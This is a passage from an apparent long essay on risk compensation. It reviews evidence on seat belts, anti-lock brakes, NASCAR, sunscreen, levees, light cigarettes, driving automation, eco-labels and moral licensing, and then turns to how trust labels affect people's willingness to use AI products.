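Seat-belt laws allow a cleaner test. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths outside cars should rise as more drivers buckle up. American states also passed their laws in different years, which lets researchers separate the effect of a law from the national trend.

*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used figures on belt use and deaths from all fifty states and the District of Columbia between 1983 and 1997. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, compared with 11 for laws that let police fine only drivers they had stopped for something else. Each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists showed no statistically significant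 change.

Cohen and Einav could also explain why some earlier researchers had found compensation. People are more likely to buckle up where and when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts cause no deaths. Cohen and Einav reproduced some of the earlier findings when they ignored this link, but the effect on people outside cars was no longer significant when they used only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused.

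Belts still saved fewer lives than the government expected. Officials estimated that raising national use from 68 to 90 percent would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav's estimates ranged from about 1,500 to 3,000. Part of the gap could come from drivers who took extra risks that endangered only themselves. Part could also arise because cautious drivers, who were less likely to crash anyway, tend to buckle up first. Only about 5,000 people a year died outside cars, compared with 35,000 inside them, so a small rise in deaths outside cars could have escaped notice, but a rise large enough to cancel the lives saved by belts would have been hard to miss.

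*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. It found that the stricter laws cut deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent, and its main estimates again showed no effect on people outside. But in three of the four versions of the analysis that gave populous states more weight, deaths outside cars rose after states tightened a weak law. These results are consistent with some compensation, but not with Peltzman's claim that it was "virtually complete".

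### Brakes that drivers can feel

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer and usually stops sooner on a slippery road. A study of German crash records predicted that fitting them to every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent. To test the brakes, Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm randomly assigned working taxi drivers in Munich to cars with or without them. Random assignment matters because private buyers choose their own brakes, and German insurance data suggested that riskier drivers may have been more likely to choose anti-lock ones.

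*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a test of risk homeostasis, the theory that each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behaviour to return to it. The researchers collected accident records from 1981 to 1983 and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do in some conditions. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a review chapter by the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, reports that some kinds of crash became less common and others more common, but the total number did not change.

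The crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented. Evans concluded that the brakes had reduced harm, but by less than expected. The researchers would have missed this benefit if they had counted only crashes, because the crash count looks like full compensation.

Later studies of private cars, collected in Evans's *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (1998), had mixed results. American insurance data showed no change in how often cars crashed or how badly, a Canadian analysis found 9 percent fewer claims but 10 percent costlier ones, and another study estimated that crash risk fell by 6 to 8 percent. In Evans's own data from five states, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32 percent less likely to run into the car ahead on a wet road, but 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind by another car. Part of that risk may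 have moved to the following car, which couldn't stop as quickly. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, noted that an apparent rise in single-vehicle crashes almost completely cancelled the advantage of anti-lock brakes, and that some researchers blamed faster driving.

In an experiment on private roads, drivers waiting at a junction decided when it was too late to cross in front of an approaching car. Giving them a car that accelerated faster should have added half a second to their safety margin, but they lost 0.37 seconds of that gain, or 74 percent, by accepting shorter gaps. Swedish drivers with studded tyres also took a bend faster than drivers without them, but they still had a larger margin before they would skid.

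### Racing drivers

Stock-car racing removes many of the differences that complicate research on public roads. Drivers of similar skill race similar cars around the same tracks, mostly in dry weather, and every crash is recorded. Drivers also have an unusually strong reason to take risks, because a dangerous overtaking move can win a race. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied the American series NASCAR from 1972 to 1993, when it introduced several safety improvements. Their main estimate was that making cars 10 percent safer led to about 2 percent more reckless driving, as quoted in Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). They found the same tendency in five drivers with long careers, which makes it less likely that bolder newcomers explain the result.

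If "10 percent safer" means that each crash causes 10 percent fewer injuries, and reckless driving raises the number of crashes by 2 percent, injuries fall by about 8 percent (0.90 × 1.02 ≈ 0.92). The rebound is about 18 percent of the expected reduction. In *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (Insurance Journal, 2007), Sobel said the sport would get more accidents and fewer injuries, which he called a "win-win situation" because fans like crashes.

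In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) examined races before and after NASCAR required a device that restrains the driver's head and neck in a crash. The device protects only the driver, who also decides how hard to race. After it was required, serious injuries to drivers nearly disappeared, but accidents became more common and the risk to spectators and pit crews rose.

The organisers compensated as well. In 2010, NASCAR dropped its penalty for "bump-drafting", in which a driver pushes the car ahead to gain speed, on its fastest tracks. It also allowed more engine power at certain races. A spokesman told ABC News' *The New NASCAR* (2010) that drivers would be able to race more aggressively, "and that's a result of the safety efforts" of the past few years. Attendance and television audiences had been falling, so the organisers had a commercial reason to make racing more exciting,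 and the safety work gave them grounds to think the added risk was acceptable. A study of how drivers respond to a fixed set of rules would miss the organisers' response.

### Sunscreen

In a trial published in 1999, Autier and colleagues randomly assigned 87 French and Swiss holidaymakers aged 18 to 24 a sunscreen with a protection factor of 10 or 30, without telling them which. The group with the stronger sunscreen spent an average of 72.6 hours in the sun over the holiday, against 58.2 hours for the other group. They sunbathed for half an hour longer each day, but spent about the same time on other outdoor activities. The two groups got sunburnt equally often.

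Nobody knew how strong their cream was, so a reassuring label cannot explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that people sunbathed until their skin began to redden, which took longer with the stronger cream. If so, people can compensate for protection they know nothing about, as long as they can feel its effects.

A larger French trial found no such effect. Dupuy and colleagues (2005) gave 367 seaside holidaymakers sunscreen of either factor 12 or factor 40, and labelled the factor 40 cream either "high protection" or "basic protection". Neither the higher factor nor the "high protection" label made people sunbathe longer. Together, the two trials show that compensation is possible among young people who want a tan, but not that it is usual.

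Neither trial lasted long enough to measure cancer, but a longer one in Nambour, Queensland, did. Green and colleagues asked a randomly chosen half of 1,621 adults to apply sunscreen every day and left the others to their usual habits. Over four and a half years, the daily users developed about 40 percent fewer squamous-cell skin tumours. Ten years after the trial ended, 11 of them had developed a new melanoma, compared with 22 in the other group, a difference of borderline statistical significance. These results include the effect of any extra time the daily users spent in the sun, so for ordinary residents the protection outweighed any harm from added exposure.

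### Levees and light cigarettes

Protection changes how drivers and sunbathers behave during an activity they would have taken up anyway. It can also draw people into danger they would otherwise have avoided. The geographer Gilbert White warned in 1945 that American flood defenses encouraged people to build on the protected land, a pattern researchers now call the levee effect.

New Orleans is the best-known example. After Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965, Congress approved new defences along Lake Pontchartrain. The planners justified the project mainly by the new development it would make possible. Burby (2006) reported that this development accounted for 79 percent of the benefits they claimed, and protecting existing buildings for only 21 percent. Developers then built tens of thousands of homes in the area. In 2005, the defences failed during Hurricane Katrina, and water covered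 about four fifths of the city.

There is strong evidence that building follows levees, but much weaker evidence that levees increase total harm. Suppose 100 houses stand on land that floods once in ten years, so an average of ten houses flood each year. A levee cuts the frequency to once in a hundred years, and the town grows to 400 houses. The average falls to four a year, although the flood that eventually comes reaches four times as many houses. The average would exceed its old level only if the town grew beyond 1,000 houses. That threshold would be lower if water from a broken levee did more damage than an ordinary flood, or if residents who had never seen a flood were less prepared. The effect on total harm is hard to measure because nobody knows how much a protected town would have grown without its levee, and the small floods it stopped left no damage to count.

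The evidence against "light" cigarettes is stronger. Manufacturers lowered the amount of tar that smoking machines measured partly by putting tiny holes in the filter to dilute the smoke with air. Smokers took larger and more frequent puffs to get the nicotine they wanted, and many covered the holes with their lips or fingers. This is what Bromley and Powell call means–ends decoupling, because the cigarettes passed the test but reduced what smokers inhaled by far less than the stated amount.

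Harris and colleagues (2004) followed about 940,000 American adults for six years. Smokers of low-tar and very low-tar filtered cigarettes died of lung cancer at about the same rate as smokers of medium-tar filtered ones. Smokers who moved from an ordinary filtered brand to a light one therefore gained little or nothing. Other changes in cigarette design may still have helped, since smokers of unfiltered high-tar cigarettes died of lung cancer more often.

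If light cigarettes were as dangerous as ordinary ones, any smoker who chose them instead of quitting was worse off. Tindle and colleagues (2006) analysed a national survey that included about 12,000 current and former smokers. Those who had used light cigarettes to reduce their health risks had less than half the odds of having quit. This does not prove that the label kept them smoking, because people who found it hard to quit may have turned to light cigarettes for that reason. Still, the finding makes net harm likely, because light cigarettes had almost no benefit per cigarette, and the harm to even a small number of people who kept smoking because of them would outweigh it. The United States banned the words "light", "low" and "mild" from cigarette marketing in 2010.

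Smokers drew harder on the cigarette because they wanted nicotine, whatever they believed about its safety. The label's reassurance affected their decision to keep smoking at all. Removing the reassuring word from the packet could therefore correct their beliefs about safety without changing how hard they inhaled.

### Driving automation

Drivers rarely notice some of the safety technology now in cars, such as automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a crash is close. They use other features all the time, such as partial automation, which steers within the lane and keeps a set distance from the car ahead while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road.

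Emergency braking and similar crash-avoidance features have a good record. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurer-funded American research body, compared claims for cars with different combinations of these features. The most basic bundle reduced claims for damage to other people's property by 13 percent and claims for injuries to others by 9 percent, while the most comprehensive reduced them by 39 and 21 percent (Claims Journal, 2026). The average claim became more expensive, partly because sensors are costly to replace and partly because the features prevent many cheap, low-speed collisions. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* attributes much of the improvement to automatic braking in reverse, since parking accidents account for most claims.

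Partial automation has not shown a comparable benefit. According to CleanTechnica (2024), Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and emergency braking had 8 percent fewer property-damage claims than those without, but adding Nissan's partial automation brought no further reduction. eDriving describes a similar result for BMWs, where adaptive cruise control was linked to a 25 percent reduction in property-damage claims and the partial automation system brought no significant further reduction. Insurance claims are an imprecise measure of these systems' effects because they do not record whether the system was on, and most come from low-speed collisions, while the systems are meant for fast roads.

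Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, therefore used police-reported crashes to study the same Nissan and BMW models. She looked only at rear-end and lane-departure crashes on the kinds of road where drivers are supposed to use the systems. According to Automotive Fleet, her data covered 17 states from 2013 to 2022, but she too could not tell whether the automation was on. She found no convincing extra benefit. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, said in IIHS (2024) that partial automation was "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". Newer cars may do better. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, found significantly fewer relevant injury crashes among cars with lane centring, as well as among those with emergency braking.

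A lack of benefit is consistent with risk compensation, but it could also mean that the automation prevents few crashes in the first place. CleanTechnica notes that cars using adaptive cruise control keep longer distances and change lanes less, which ought to help, but research on attention suggests why it might not help much. In a four-week trial by Reagan and colleagues (2021), 20 volunteers drove cars with driver assistance. After a month with a system that controlled both steering and speed, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. The sample was small, but a test on drivers' first day with the system would have missed this change.

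Crash investigations provide similar evidence. In 2024, the US regulator closed an inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had played an apparent role. These crashes show that misuse can kill, but without a comparison of miles driven, they don't show whether Autopilot raised the overall risk. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) describes a survey in which respondents ranked misuse of these systems and distraction by in-car features above mechanical problems, but this is evidence of opinion and doesn't measure what causes crashes.

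The design of a driving assistance system can affect how much drivers disengage. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* compares systems from Ford and Nissan, which stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, with systems from General Motors and Tesla, which stop steering. If a small correction turns off the steering assistance, drivers have a reason not to make one.

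In a driverless taxi, the passenger has nothing to pay attention to. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo has to report even minor incidents, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's rate per mile was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often and were rear-ended 40 percent less often. The comparison relies partly on the researchers' judgement and applies only to the cars and places they studied.

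With a rate that low, wider deployment can reduce harm, depending on what it replaces. Over a distance in which human drivers would have 100 such crashes, Waymo's cars would have 32. If every driverless mile replaced a human-driven one, there would be 68 fewer crashes. If only half did, and the rest came from trips that people would otherwise have made by train or not at all, there would be 18 fewer. The total would rise only if less than about a third of the miles replaced human driving. Miles that a taxi drives empty between passengers don't replace human driving, so they lower that share.

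Passengers can still respond to a safer self-driving taxi by travelling more, but they cannot make it drive faster. Maheshri and Winston expect this to make research easier, because the driver's appetite for risk no longer distorts the crash data. But the company chooses the cities, roads and weather in which its cars operate, and a good safety record on easy streets could persuade it or a regulator to accept harder ones.

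### When compensation is strong

In a 2000 review, the road-safety researcher James Hedlund proposed an index for predicting whether a safety measure will lead people to compensate by taking more risk. Its main conditions for compensation are that people notice the protection, gain something by taking more risk, and control how much risk they take. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish research centre, included the index in its own review.

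Few drivers know about the side-guard beams in their car doors, so Evans, in a chapter for Science Serving Society, expects the beams to have almost no effect on how people drive. Better brakes are more likely to change driving because drivers feel them work on every trip. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) found that Norwegian taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car ahead more closely, while airbags, which do nothing until a crash, seemed to make no difference.

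People can end up less safe when they notice a protection that does very little. In a five-year study of 400 painted pedestrian crossings and 400 unpainted ones, cars hit 177 people on the painted crossings and 31 on the unpainted ones. The painted crossings had more foot traffic, but even after allowing for that, people using them were about twice as likely to be hit. Evans attributes this to the paint making pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful. The people who chose the painted crossings may also have been slower or less confident.

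The other two conditions help explain why results differ between measures that people notice equally well. A racing driver who is better protected can win by taking more risks, and a sunbather can get a deeper tan by staying out longer, but someone wearing a seat belt on the way to work gains little from taking corners faster. Smokers had almost complete control over how hard they inhaled, while a taxi passenger has almost none over the driving. Someone who gives an AI agent access to their files can meet all three conditions.

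Evans summarised the road evidence with a number, f, which is the rebound with its sign reversed, so a measure with an f below −1 does net harm. He placed seat-belt laws between −0.1 and 0.2, which allows for the possibility that buckling up reminds people of danger and makes them slightly more careful. Anti-lock brakes and studded tyres fell between −1 and 0, and the painted crossings fell below −1. The OECD reviewed the field in 1990 and concluded that road users adapt to safety measures, though not consistently, and that this generally reduces the benefit without eliminating it.

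## Eco-labels and the amount people consume

An eco-label is meant to move people to a cleaner product while the amount they buy stays the same. The benefit shrinks if a household that switches to a labelled washing powder also starts washing more often.

A label can increase consumption in two ways. First, it can lead people to buy a product that is cheaper to run or that they feel less guilty about using, so they use it more. A family that follows an energy label and buys an efficient heater pays less for each hour of heating, so it may keep the house warmer. Someone who dislikes polluting may drive more in a cleaner car because each trip causes less guilt. The second way is moral licensing, in which a good choice leaves people feeling entitled to a worse one. A shopper might buy an eco-labeled washing powder and then feel free to take an extra flight, although the powder made flying neither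 cheaper nor cleaner.

Economists have mostly measured the effect of money. *A Behavioural Rebound Effect* (Dorner, 2017) puts typical estimates of the rebound for household energy, including driving, at 5 to 40 percent. *Energy efficiency and household behavior*, a study of 563,000 Dutch households, found a rebound in home heating of 26.7 percent among owners and 41.3 percent among tenants. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2016) reviewed the field in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* and found little support for backfire, though they thought the effects on the whole economy were still poorly understood.

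Many eco-labels cannot increase consumption by saving people money, because labelled products such as organic coffee usually cost more. If people consume more of such a product because of its label, the reason must be how they see it, such as feeling less guilty or feeling that a good choice entitles them to more.

### A leaf on a taxi

In *Investigating the Effects of Eco-Friendly Service Options on Rebound Behavior in Ride-Hailing*, Zeqiri, Rietzler and Rukzio (2026) tested a green option that cost more. They asked 75 people in the United States to imagine they were meeting a friend in an hour and to choose between walking and ordering a car. The trips ranged from half a mile to two miles, with good pavements and always enough time to walk. Each person made ten choices in each of five versions of the app.

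In the control version, the app offered only petrol cars. In the other four, it also offered an electric car for a dollar more. One version marked this car only with a leaf icon. Another stated its carbon emissions and the equivalent in burned coal, a third showed how much carbon other passengers had saved by choosing it, and the fourth awarded "EcoPoints".

| Version of the app | Rides per ten trips | Share of rides in the electric car | Distances at which rides became more likely |
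|---|---|---|---|
| No green option | 6.52 | – | – |
| Leaf icon | 6.88 | 62% | 1.05 to 1.5 miles |
| Carbon figures | 6.72 | 74% | 1.25 to 2 miles |
| Other passengers' savings | 6.64 | 69% | 1.35 to 2 miles |
| Points | 6.76 | 68% | None detected |

Averaged over all distances, only the leaf had a statistically significant effect. It nearly doubled the odds that a given person would take a ride, but one option was already strongly favored in most choices, so this added about one ride in every 28 trips. The two versions with carbon information increased rides only on the longer walks. The points version had no detectable effect, but people took more rides with it than with either carbon version, so this result doesn't suggest that points are safer. On trips shorter than about a mile, none of the green options had a detectable effect.

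Even with the extra rides, the leaf would probably have reduced emissions. People took 6.52 petrol rides per ten trips without the leaf, and about 2.6 petrol rides and 4.3 electric ones with it. If all rides are equally long and an electric ride emits half as much as a petrol ride, emissions fall by 27 percent, and the extra rides cancel about 12 percent of the expected benefit. Emissions would rise only if an electric ride emitted more than about 92 percent as much as a petrol ride.

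The choices were hypothetical, so nobody paid a fare or walked two miles. Because everyone saw all five versions, some may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Real passengers often decide against walking before they open the app and see any leaf. Zeqiri and colleagues therefore describe their result as a tendency that could contribute to rebound, not as a measurement of it.

The participants' ratings suggest why a bare leaf might encourage rides. After each version, they rated how far they agreed that their choices had caused significant environmental damage compared with walking. The median was 5 out of 7 with no green option and with the carbon figures, but 4 with the leaf. The leaf didn't indicate the size of the benefit, so people could imagine a large one. However, the number of rides did not differ significantly between the leaf and the carbon figures, so the experiment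 is better evidence that vagueness affects beliefs than that it affects behaviour.

Most participants said they chose for convenience, and the green option made a convenient choice easier to justify. One wrote, "I can take the eco version so I don't feel quite as guilty." This could be a form of licensing, but the participant may simply have felt less guilty because the ride seemed less harmful, since they did not use an earlier good deed to excuse it.

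### What green buyers do

Barkemeyer, Young and Chintakayala (2023) reported two related studies in *Eco-labels, conspicuous conservation and moral licensing*. They found that eco-labelled products do well in richer economies, which use more resources overall, and that people more willing to buy environmentally friendly products have larger carbon, water and material footprints. They interpret this as an indirect rebound effect.

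Wealth could explain both patterns. A rich household can afford organic coffee and also tends to have a bigger home and take more flights. If it would have flown just as often without the coffee, the label added nothing to its footprint. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare green buyers with other people with the same income, or follow the same people before and after they start buying green.

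Jacobsen, Kotchen and Vandenbergh (2012), in *The behavioral response to voluntary provision of an environmental public good*, compared household electricity bills in Memphis, Tennessee, before and after customers joined a programme that let them pay extra for monthly blocks of green electricity. Heavy users were more likely to join. Households that bought the minimum, one block of 150 kilowatt-hours, used 2.5 percent more electricity after joining, while those that bought more did not change their use. For a household using 1,200 kilowatt-hours a month, the increase would be 30 kilowatt-hours, a fifth of the green electricity it had bought. The programme would therefore still reduce pollution, provided the payments led to green generation that would not have happened anyway.

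For a small charge, the Californian utility PG&E promised to offset all the carbon emissions from a customer's electricity by paying for projects such as tree planting. Harding and Rapson (2018) found in *Does Absolution Promote Sin?* that households used 1 to 3 percent more electricity after enrolling.

Harding and Rapson explain the increase by guilt rather than licensing. In their model, a household keeps using electricity until the benefit of one more unit equals its price plus the guilt it causes. The offset replaces the guilt with a small charge, and if the charge is smaller than the guilt was, the household uses more. The model predicts the largest increase among the people who cared most about the damage, because guilt had been holding them back the most. But the researchers could not rule out that some households enrolled because they already expected to use more electricity.

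If the offsets work, the extra electricity use adds no net emissions, because the utility offsets that too. If they don't reduce emissions at all, emissions rise by 1 to 3 percent. A household that uses 3 percent more electricity still causes less pollution than before as long as at least 3 percent of the promised reductions are real.

Buyers may give little thought to how much a green product achieves. *Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation* (Rodemeier, 2023) reports an experiment with 255,000 customers of a delivery service that sold carbon offsets. More people bought an offset when it was cheaper, but not when it covered more carbon. In a survey, consumers said they would pay €238 to prevent a tonne of emissions, but their purchases implied that they would pay nothing for the carbon itself. The implied figure rose to €16 when the company told customers that it was contributing to the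 cost. The customers seem to have valued the act of offsetting more than its result.

### How much of this is moral licensing?

Laboratory experiments can separate licensing from the response to lower damage. Dorner paid 215 students in Melbourne to decode six-letter words, usually at 60 cents a word. Each decoded word also reduced a donation to a tree-planting charity, by 54 cents in some rounds and 36 in others. A student could undo a third of a word's damage by decoding one extra letter, and all of it by decoding three, but this left less time to earn money.

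When the damage per word fell from 54 cents to 36, the students' extra effort fell by about 15 percent. Dorner reports a "behavioural rebound" of 31 percent, and another version of *A Behavioural Rebound Effect* gives 32 percent. This figure is the fall in effort divided by the 50 percent rise in what students could earn for each dollar of damage. It does not measure how much of the expected benefit the charity lost. That loss was about 14 percent, because the damage depends on the extra letters that students left undone, and these rose only from 69.6 to 74.3 percent of the possible total.

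To test for licensing, Dorner let 96 of the students choose between the two damage levels at no cost. The 85 who chose the lower level then reduced their extra effort more than students who had been assigned it, and the same measure of rebound rose to 90 percent. This fits licensing, since choosing the lower level was a good deed, but the margin of error was 80 points either way. The version published in 2019, *A behavioral rebound effect*, describes the evidence as "consistent with moral licensing".

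A larger experiment found that people were less generous when their choices did less damage, but it found no moral licensing. Mathex, Ibanez and Préget (2023), in *Distinguishing economic and moral compensation in the rebound effect*, asked 1,622 people in France to divide ten euros between themselves and a carbon-offset organisation, with a one in ten chance that the decision would count. Each euro they kept also reduced the organisation's donation, by one euro in some groups and by 50 cents in others. Participants gave an average of €6.54 when keeping money did more damage and €6.03 when it did less. By those averages, the change in behaviour cancelled about 44 percent of what the organisation would have gained from the lower damage.

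Before deciding, some participants read a text asking them to imagine that they had reduced their carbon footprint. They gave slightly more than the control group, €6.24 against €6.06, though the difference could be chance. They should have given less if good deeds make people feel free to behave worse. Others imagined that their footprint had grown, and they gave €6.56, apparently to make amends. So feeling virtuous doesn't explain why people gave less when keeping money did less damage.

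Some field evidence looks like licensing. Tiefenbeck and colleagues (2013) found that residents of an apartment complex who received a water-saving campaign used 6 percent less water but 5.6 percent more electricity than residents who did not. Saving water does not make electricity cheaper or cleaner, so a lower price or less pollution is unlikely to explain the increase.

The wider research on licensing has not replicated well, however. Blanken and colleagues (2015) combined 91 studies and found a small to medium effect, but journals are more likely to publish positive results, which inflates such averages. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, avoided that problem by choosing published experiments at random and repeating them with samples two and a half times as large. Of the 25 original findings, 73 percent had shown licensing. In the repeats, only 8 percent did,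 while 72 percent showed no effect. The other 20 percent, including two experiments on environmental behaviour, showed the opposite, with one good deed leading to another.

The original experiments were mostly too small to be reliable. If the true effects were as small as those in the repeats, a typical original study had about an 11 percent chance of detecting one. *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain* describes a similar failure to find an effect, with 1,765 participants. Remembering past green behaviour did not make them less willing to act green in future or reduce their support for a green energy policy.

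Licensing may still occur when other people are watching. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and corrected for publication bias. The effect was moderate, at about half a standard deviation, when someone observed the participants and close to zero when nobody did. This suggests that licensing depends on having a good reputation rather than on privately feeling virtuous. That could explain why Donnelly and colleagues found so little in their replications, which were all online.

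This makes licensing a doubtful explanation for the private choices of someone ordering a taxi on a phone. It may be more plausible for a company that has publicly announced a good deed, but these experiments tested only individuals.

### Labels that improved choices

In several field trials, eco-labels worked as intended. Lohmann and colleagues (2022) put carbon labels on meals in university cafeterias and analysed more than 80,000 choices. Customers became 2.7 percentage points less likely to choose a high-carbon meal, and average emissions per meal fell by about 4 percent. Brunner and colleagues (2018) found a similar reduction of 3.6 percent after a Swedish university restaurant introduced traffic-light labels.

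These cafeteria trials show that labels can change which product people choose, but they are a weak test of whether labels make people consume more, because most people eat one lunch a day whatever the label says. Electricity use is a better test because a household can easily use more of it. In randomised trials with 600,000 American households, summarised in a University of Bayreuth seminar outline, Allcott (2011) found that letters comparing a household's electricity use with its neighbours' reduced consumption by an average of 2 percent. Those letters reported each household's total use, whereas an eco-label usually describes the damage from one unit.

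Certification schemes try to reduce damage earlier, when companies grow, catch or cut the product. Carlson and colleagues (2018) used satellite data to compare Indonesian palm-oil plantations certified by the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, an industry and conservation body, with similar uncertified plantations. They estimated that certification reduced the rate of forest loss by a third, from 9.8 to 6.6 percent a year. It had no detectable effect on fires or on forest loss in peatlands, where clearing releases especially large amounts of carbon.

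The total benefit was small because most certified plantations had little forest left to protect. By 2015, certified plantations held less than 1 percent of the forest remaining inside Indonesian oil-palm plantations. Companies with the least forest left to clear could meet the standard most easily. Carlson and colleagues measured forest loss and fires, not output, so their results do not show whether certification increased total palm oil production. Buyers who would otherwise have avoided palm oil might have accepted a certified version, and their demand could have led to new planting elsewhere. Comparing plantations would not reveal this, just as testing the school's chatbot would not reveal the 950 new accounts.

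### A badge or a number

A vague label may license more use than specific information does. For the school, the leaf would correspond to a badge on the chatbot that reads "safe for pupils", and the carbon figures to a statement that one user in a hundred still gets a seriously harmful answer each year. A head teacher who sees only the badge may assume the rate is close to zero. She might then give every pupil an account, or let the chatbot comment on essays about family life, when the true rate would have made her hesitate.

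The evidence for this is only suggestive. The leaf made rides seem less damaging than the carbon figures did, but it did not lead to significantly more rides. Customers in Rodemeier's study did not respond to changes in the size of the benefit, so a head teacher might also find a 75 percent cut in harmful answers as reassuring as a 90 percent cut. Zeqiri and colleagues recommend keeping green options and stating the true size of their benefit. For a chatbot, the remaining harm would be at least as useful to know as the reduction. A head teacher who reads that a chatbot "cuts harmful answers by 75 percent" might take that as a reason to buy a thousand accounts. An estimate that ten pupils a year will be harmed if a thousand use it would let the head teacher judge whether a thousand is too many.

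## Trust labels and visible protections in AI products

Several researchers have tested how a safety badge affects people's willingness to use an AI system. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum et al., 2026) reports three experiments that used invented systems such as MyJob, which screens job applications. Participants imagined applying for a job through MyJob, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it and how willing they would be to use such a system. Some also saw a label certifying MyJob as trustworthy AI, with a short explanation of the label.

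MyJob did not exist, so the label could not reflect any improvement in it. Everyone read about the same system, but people who saw the label were more willing to use it. In the first experiment, with 128 participants, the label raised participants' intention to use MyJob by 1.1 points. In the second, with 232, a plain label raised it by 2.2 points and a label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5.

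Those participants were recruited through social media and personal messages, and many were students. The third experiment used 846 people chosen to match the British population by age, gender and ethnicity, and the effect was smaller. Average intention was 4.04 with the label and 3.40 without it, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The label had about the same effect for a system that screens applicants as for one that recommends songs, although participants agreed that more was at stake in screening applicants.

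The label also lowered ratings of an unlabelled product. After rating the first system, participants rated a second one that had no label. Those who had just seen a labelled system gave the second an average intention score of 3.03, compared with 3.32 among those who had seen no label. They also thought it less competent and reliable. A company with a good system could therefore lose customers because a competitor had paid for certification. This gives the company a reason to get certified too, which could raise standards or create a market for certificates that are easy to get.

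The differences may be smaller for real products. In the third experiment, the researchers told participants when a system had not received a certification label, which few companies would announce about their own product. Part of the gap between 4.04 and 3.40 may thus be a penalty for lacking a label. Intentions are also weaker evidence than behaviour, and the participants answered as job applicants, who rarely get to choose the software an employer buys.

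In the formula for total harm, this kind of label lowers perceived risk but not harm per use. The break-even factor is then 1, so any growth in use raises total harm unless the system replaces something worse. A real certificate could also reduce harm per use, because auditors can demand repairs before awarding it. The experiments excluded that benefit by design, so they measure how much a label reassures people, not whether certified systems are safer.

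### What a real label covers

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) examines an existing label, the Digital Trust Label. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, awards it to digital services that pass an audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The researchers asked 302 Swiss adults to pick one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). Participants rated their willingness to use each system from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated the same systems again as if the systems had earned it.

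Willingness rose from 52.9 to 61.3 for high-stakes uses and from 71.5 to 76.2 for low-stakes uses. Trust rose by 9.1 and 6.6 points respectively. The researchers classed these effects as small to medium, with standardised sizes between 0.27 and 0.51. There was no control group that rated the systems twice without seeing the label, so some participants may have raised their scores because they guessed what the researchers expected. These figures are therefore less reliable than a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

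Ratings rose most where people had been most reluctant to accept AI, which is also where mistakes do the most harm. Ratings for low-stakes uses had less room to rise, which may explain part of the difference. De Almeida and colleagues found no such pattern. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, though, a label would do more to encourage people to accept an AI diagnosis than an AI playlist.

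The label's criteria do not cover how often the AI is right, which a patient would want to know. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people before the survey, and some noticed this omission and worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 thought that the criterion "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected. In the survey, 81 percent preferred an AI system with the label but only 55 percent agreed that it addressed their concerns about AI, so many people apparently wanted the label even though it did not address their concerns.

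A certificate can also remain valid after the system it covers has changed. The Digital Trust Label lasts three years, with two audits in that time. A developer may replace the model behind a chatbot several times in the same period. A school that bought the chatbot because of its label would have to trust that the auditors' findings still applied.

*In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that trust seals generally had no effect on participants' trust in an AI system, and increased it only among people who trusted the institution that issued them. This may be one reason the results for MyJob were strong, since the explanation in the third experiment described a specialised foundation, a panel of experts and criteria proposed by a European Commission expert group. A badge from an unknown issuer, or from the developer itself, might persuade far fewer people.

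The choice of reassuring word seems to matter less. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 online participants read guidelines for either trustworthy or reliable AI, then answered questions about driver-assistance systems described with the same word. "Trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, but it did not change people's intention to use it. Since both groups read a favourable description, the experiment cannot show whether either word works better than no label.

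### Labels that help people choose

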